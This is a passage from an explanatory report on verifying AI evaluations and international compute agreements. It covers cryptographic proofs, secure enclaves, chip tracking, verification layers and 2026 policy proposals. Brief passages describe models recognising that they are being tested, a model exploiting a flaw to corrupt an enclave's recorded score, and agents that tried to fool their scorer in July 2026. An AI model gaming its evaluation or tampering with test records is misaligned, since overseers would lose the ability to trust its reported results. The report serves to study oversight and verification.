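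Rounding raises the identity problem again in another form. Computers usually run models with rounded decimals, and the result depends on the order of the steps. If a machine rounds to a whole number after each addition, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama differed from the original at 7% to 9% of positions. The effect on benchmark scores can be small. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But the proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a developer would have to serve that version to customers for the proof to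 cover the model they use.

Checkers who need less certainty can use methods that take less computation. In one, someone who has the model recomputes parts of a suspicious answer and checks whether the internal values roughly match. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another, in which the developer reveals only the values along one path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof includes some of the weights, so a developer that keeps its model secret would have to limit the number of such checks.

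Proofs about training are further behind. They could help check a claim such as Moonshot's about what it left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested such proofs on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for one about a hundred times larger. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer could prove only a sample of the training this way.

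The main drawback for secret tests is that the developer has to see each question to compute the answer and the proof. An evaluator could publish a fingerprint of its questions in advance and reveal them only on the day of the test, which would stop the developer from training on them first. But each question could serve as a secret test only once. The NSA could not use this method for its classified hacking test unless it was willing to show the developer the questions.

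| Method | Hides the weights | Hides the questions from the developer | Whom the checker must trust | Largest model in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed company statement | Yes | No | The signer | Any |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip maker, and often a cloud company | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Nobody in particular, if the mathematics and software are sound | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |

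### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature from an enclave doesn't show that the test was a good one. The enclave will sign a misleading score if the questions are too easy, the grader passes answers that give dangerous instructions after a warning, or the model recognises that it is being tested. These flaws are harder for outsiders to notice when the questions are secret. A second evaluator could read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish an opinion of their quality.

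A developer could also run many tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. Suppose Larkfield tests ten versions on the 400 questions, and each version has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to any question. The lowest of the ten scores would be about 3.4% on average, and all ten results could have genuine signatures. Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes results in a public log, which solves this problem if the log includes every run.

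The fingerprint covers only what went into the enclave, which is usually much less than what customers use. A company surrounds its model with instructions, filters, search tools and software that lets the model operate a computer. Larkfield could add the filters to the enclave and fingerprint them, but it changes them often, and each change would require a new test or an argument that the old result still applies. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Fingerprints would make that easy to enforce, because a test result would lapse once its fingerprint no longer matched the one customers see.

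Other risks come from how a company uses its models. Charnock and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what evaluators miss when they test models only from outside. A sealed test of the same model's answers would not have revealed it either.

A capable model may even be able to corrupt the enclave's own record. The enclave fingerprints each layer as it loads, so a model that later exploited a flaw in the test program could change the score without changing any fingerprint already in the report. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its weights or its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop, but that seems optimistic. The agents that tried to fool their scorer in July 2026 would have had the same incentive inside an enclave.

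Anyone who relies on an enclave also has to trust the company that made the chip. If the manufacturer leaked the secret keys or certified a false key, a forged report would look exactly like a real one. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, by the security company CENSUS, tested the same family of Google cloud machines that hosted the Gemini trial. It found that the basic protections worked as intended, but that users could not see the source code of some firmware and had to trust services run by the vendors. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of earlier enclaves, and manufacturers have had to fix them.

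A company that wants to protect its secrets from a competitor may accept this level of trust, but a government would find it much harder to accept when the chip maker is in a rival country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the enclaves in these trials, are all American, so a Chinese official might suspect that the US government could forge a report or read the questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that this kind of confidentiality is unlikely to withstand every state.

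Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. This makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose an American and a Chinese enclave each have a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of each other. The chance that both are compromised, and so could report the same false score, is 1%. But the weights and questions would be in both machines, so the chance that at least one leaks them is 19%. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this trade-off because they don't depend on anyone's chip, which makes them attractive for open-weight models and for questions that don't need to be secret.

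## Checking an agreement between states on large-scale AI development

An enclave's signature can prove what one chip did. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of large models, each would also want to know about any chips the other had not declared. No such agreement exists, and work on verifying one consists of designs and small pilots.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give one of the most detailed designs. Organisations in each state would confidentially declare their large collections of AI chips and what they use them for. Checkers would then have to establish four things:

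1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work complied with the agreed rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The state has no large collection of undeclared chips.

A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever of the four methods is least likely to be detected. Suppose checkers would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres. The state would then build a hidden data centre and have a 70% chance of avoiding detection.

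### Why checkers would measure computing power

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for measuring computing power. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount developers use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large amounts of it are easy to detect. Governments can deny access to chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Engineers can measure computing power in agreed units, and only a few companies have enough for frontier AI.

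Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity, data or algorithms instead. Electricity has so many other uses that checkers would have to examine much more than AI, and stored data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up so little space.

New chips are easiest to track from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that besides TSMC, the industry depends on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and on three producers of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check whether a random sample is still where the owner says. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor space or its number of lithography machines.

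Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but located the buildings housing only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Governments with intelligence agencies and compulsory declarations would find many more chips, but they would need to find nearly all of them.

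### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the agreement bans any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more without permission. A state wants to do one secretly in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It needs

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site draws about 45 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, so this site would be hard to hide above ground.

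Now suppose that better training methods produce an equally capable model with a third of the operations.

| Training run | Operations | Days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10²⁶ | 90 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Three times as efficient | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 90 | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| Three times as efficient, and slower | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 180 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |

The more efficient run stays below 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't break the rule. To keep banning models of this capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold to a third of its old value and look for much smaller sites. A state willing to spread the run over 180 days could use a site too small for satellites to find reliably, with fewer than 0.03% of the world's frontier chips.

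Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Monitoring of known chips is affected much less, because inspectors can watch every known chip, however few a violation takes. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not what governments would tolerate.

Baker and colleagues accept that no such agreement can hold back a capability forever. They think verification can give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If this work takes longer than expected, the parties could also limit chip production.

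A pause has a similar time limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. The follower catches up partly by learning from the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. But both countries keep acquiring chips, and the more chips a country has, the less warning the other gets if it breaks the agreement. In the example above, a country that doubled its chips to 64,000 during the pause could finish the original run in 45 days instead of 90, leaving the other side half as long to notice and respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9, though the exact month depends on the assumptions.

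### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that, if fully developed, could be enough to answer all four questions without the other layers.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the model, code and data behind each result. Verifiers would then see what the chip did instead of inferring it. Manufacturers could also deal with hidden sites by making chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence.

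The record of such security features is mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. A hostile state would have far more resources than a student. Many hardware flaws are also permanent, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's AI, though requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk. This layer would give the most detailed evidence, but it is probably the furthest from ready.

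Network taps, the second layer, are separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. If the traffic doesn't fit the declared job, either the declaration is false or the chips are also doing something else. Both sides can inspect the taps, and engineers can design them for security instead of speed. But taps are useless if the chips encrypt their traffic and the owner won't share the key. The most thorough version would also require chip companies to redesign the equipment that connects their chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a simpler point, the link between a data centre and the outside world. This would produce evidence about declared data centres, but the paper doesn't cover undeclared chips.

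The third layer is sensors, such as power meters, that would show roughly how much work a data centre did. Checkers would compare that with the declared jobs. Suppose a site draws 45 megawatts but its declared work should need only 30. The checkers would ask what the other 15 were for, since that is enough for the more efficient training run in the table. They would also rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust, to see whether the results matched.

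A state could try to hide secret work by declaring deliberately wasteful code, running a more efficient version, and using the computing capacity this frees. It could also fabricate results that pass a check that reruns only part of the work. Even with honest data, a 5% measurement error at a data centre drawing 1,000 megawatts is 50 megawatts, more than the original run needed. The instruments could be simple and work with existing chips, but accurate accounting might require one per chip, or millions in total. Researchers have also not fully worked out how to convert physical readings into a number of operations.

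Some of this equipment is in trials. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is fitting racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so Lucid can't choose which results to show. These trials cover only a few racks, which hold far fewer than 32,000 chips.

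The other three layers rely on people. In the fourth, employees report violations to the checkers. The agreement could let staff see some of what their employer has declared, so that they would recognise a lie. It could also guarantee them regular in-person meetings with checkers, so that a government couldn't silence them just by blocking their messages. Finally, it could pay them for reporting, as Wasil and colleagues note the US securities regulator does, by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Awards in one case, over Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, came to $83 million.

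Large-scale AI development involves many people who could report violations. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, not counting many who build and maintain data centres. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they could start soon. But a state could give secret work to a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. That group could become even smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

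Interviews are the fifth layer. Unlike whistleblowers, who choose to talk, interviewees may give something away by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague about what a building is for. Inspectors could also begin interviews on short notice, but well-rehearsed staff might lie convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

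The sixth layer is spying by national intelligence agencies, which already happens and doesn't require the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But other countries can't easily check secret sources, so a country without a large intelligence service might have to trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States. Baker and colleagues worked from unclassified material and could not establish how well this layer would perform.

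### Why one layer is not enough

A state trying to cheat would have to defeat every layer of verification in use, and defeating one can expose it to another. For example, secretly altering a chip's design normally requires approval from several people at the manufacturer, any of whom might reveal the change.

The benefit of using several layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose a violation has a 50% chance of escaping each of three layers. It escapes all three 12.5% of the time if the layers fail independently, but 50% of the time if the same precaution defeats all of them. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower. It is less convincing for whistleblowers, interviews and human spies, since keeping the circle of conspirators small enough could defeat all three.

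Several layers of verification also help when evidence is ambiguous. An unexplained 15 megawatts of power use might indicate a secret training run or a badly calibrated meter, and a government would be reckless to impose sanctions on that basis alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that checkers first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and only then demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. Interviews or network records could settle the question before a pause or penalties were needed.

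In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reached a similar view in April 2026, noting that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that aren't yet good enough for governments to rely on.

### Inspectors now or hardware later

Other proposals use many of the same tools but differ on where to start. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by what they require. Governments can use five of them without the suspected country's consent: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial records. Three more require inspectors to have access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden uses, require rules on how companies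 make chips.

Sorting the methods this way shows what a government could do before any treaty exists. For instance, a sudden rise in imports of AI chips might reveal an undeclared project. But there are known ways to evade each method. A state could put its data centre inside a power plant to hide the electricity use, pump the heat into a lake, or buy chips through shell companies. Automatic reporting has a modest precedent in graphics cards that Nvidia designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

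*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI would most likely kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report claims that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately.

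A more technical way to check a chip's location is to have it answer signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever answered is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A state could defeat this check by extracting the chip's secret key and having another device answer in its place.

In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to analyse confidential data. The researchers were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such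 as weapons.

The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on more than one of them. Scher is an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage is an author of that report and Baker's. The main disagreement is over how much governments can do before better hardware is ready. If inspectors can do most of the verification, the obstacle is a lack of political will; otherwise, governments that want an agreement in 2029 need to pay for the hardware research now.

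### What a chip count leaves out

A chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing a country can do. If a country has only 11,000 chips of the kind in the example, it can't finish the original run in 90 days. The count does not show what the chips were used for.

AI chips might be answering customers' questions or training a new model, and most chips that can do one can also do the other. MIRI suggests several ways to tell the difference. An agreement could limit the speed of connections between chips, since large training runs need fast connections between many of them. Checkers could also observe samples of permitted work and compare their power use and network traffic with those of later jobs. MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to protect against someone trying to fool them. Chips that can only run finished models would be a stronger safeguard, but manufacturers would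 have to design them to prevent training, since a determined state might manage to train models on today's specialised chips.

A chip count is even less useful for showing that a company tested a model for dangerous abilities, because a test takes far less computing than training and would hardly show up in a data centre's total. Checkers would have to identify the exact model, then either run the test themselves or see proof, perhaps from an enclave, that someone else had run it. Baker and colleagues point out that once checkers can prove which model, data and code a developer used, they can test for compliance with many different rules, depending on what the parties agreed.

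Small-scale use is another gap. The design covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a finished model running on far fewer could help with a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues think only the on-chip features and the network taps might be precise enough to control such use. They also stress that a state can comply with a badly chosen technical rule and still build something dangerous.

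### Spies, soldiers and scattered chips

Inspectors could use their access to steal secrets, and a tap or sensor could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design for these devices. The host could take random samples apart and keep the rest off the internet. The checking state would supply and secure a computer cluster to receive confidential data, inside a room that the host controls. The host would search people as they left, block radio signals and let out only a small amount of information, such as a yes or no. Information barriers for inspecting nuclear warheads use the same principle.

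These precautions would make theft much harder, but a spy could still bribe a guard, as at any data centre. Even a list of data centre locations is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

Military work in the same data centres is harder to check because a government won't show a rival what its armed forces are computing. In principle, an automatic check could avoid this by reporting only whether a job was a forbidden training run. If the government refused even that, inspectors might still count the chips, measure power use and confirm a limit on the connections between chips, without learning what the work was.

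Exempting military sites altogether would defeat the agreement, because a single 45-megawatt site would be large enough for the original run. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any hardware that inspectors can't verify is switched off and continuously checked to ensure it stays off. As a last resort, the whole facility is shut down. No government is likely to accept either step for computers its armed forces depend on. States might therefore have to move military work to separate sites and agree on a maximum size for them, which would leave some risk of cheating below that limit.

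Close monitoring of large data centres also encourages cheats to divide a training run among many small ones. This makes inspections and satellite images less useful. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training models this way. Tracking chips from the factory still works, because it would show that 11,000 chips were missing however many sites they were spread across. Splitting the work among many sites also tends to involve more people who might report it.

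Hiding a data centre under water raises similar issues. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable such sites are or established whether they could be large enough to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build them, so a state that hired one would create more potential witnesses.

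Finally, some states may refuse to join. They could train dangerous models themselves or rent chips to a member that wanted to cheat. Members could refuse to sell them chips, chip-making equipment or cloud computing. That would work fairly well against a country with few chips of its own, but not against the United States or China. According to Epoch's data, China has about 1.12 million frontier chips, roughly 35 times as many as the original run needs. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the best-known frontier developers.

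### What the proposals of 2026 would check

The political proposals of 2026 contain much less verification than these designs. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

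The letter argues that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It doesn't call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz endorsed the request and described it as preparation for future coordination. The letter includes no verification method, but the research that Baker and colleagues recommend would be a direct response to it.

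On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei opposes a full pause. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

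To enforce the waiting period, checkers would need to know which model a company's researchers were using. Counting chips would not help, because the company could keep all its chips busy with its older model. At an American company, embedded evaluators with access to internal records could find out which model was in use. The closest tool for checks between countries is one that Amodo wants to build. It would prove that the chips serving a company's AI research run a specific model that has passed agreed tests.

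Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The second aim makes the first harder, since China would be accepting checks from a country that refuses to sell it the best hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible trade in which the United States could relax some of its broad bans if it could verify how buyers used exported chips. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could prevent misunderstandings, but each government would still choose what to report.

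French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants on 9 November to launch the Paris Call for AI safety. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026), six countries signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with companies and civil society groups. The US Treasury secretary attended, but neither the United States nor China was among the six countries.

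The Paris Call includes more verification than the employees' letter. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection, so outsiders could compare companies more easily. Governments plan confidential whistleblower channels, which resemble Baker's fourth layer. None of the reported commitments involves counting chips or inspecting data centres. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

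Two weeks later, at a conference in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. He left governments to decide who would carry out the oversight and what they could inspect. Research on verification hardware is unlikely to be finished within a year, so a framework that met his deadline would have to rely mostly on people for verification.

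The US government has given mixed signals about joining such an agreement. While visiting China in November, Trump declared that the United States opposed any form of global AI regulation, according to Arab48's *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى رقابة دولية مستقلة على مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping, however, he said both sides wanted safeguards for AI use and would work together on rules. An agreement between only the two countries might fit both statements. They could begin with a few declared data centres on each side, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras and power meters.
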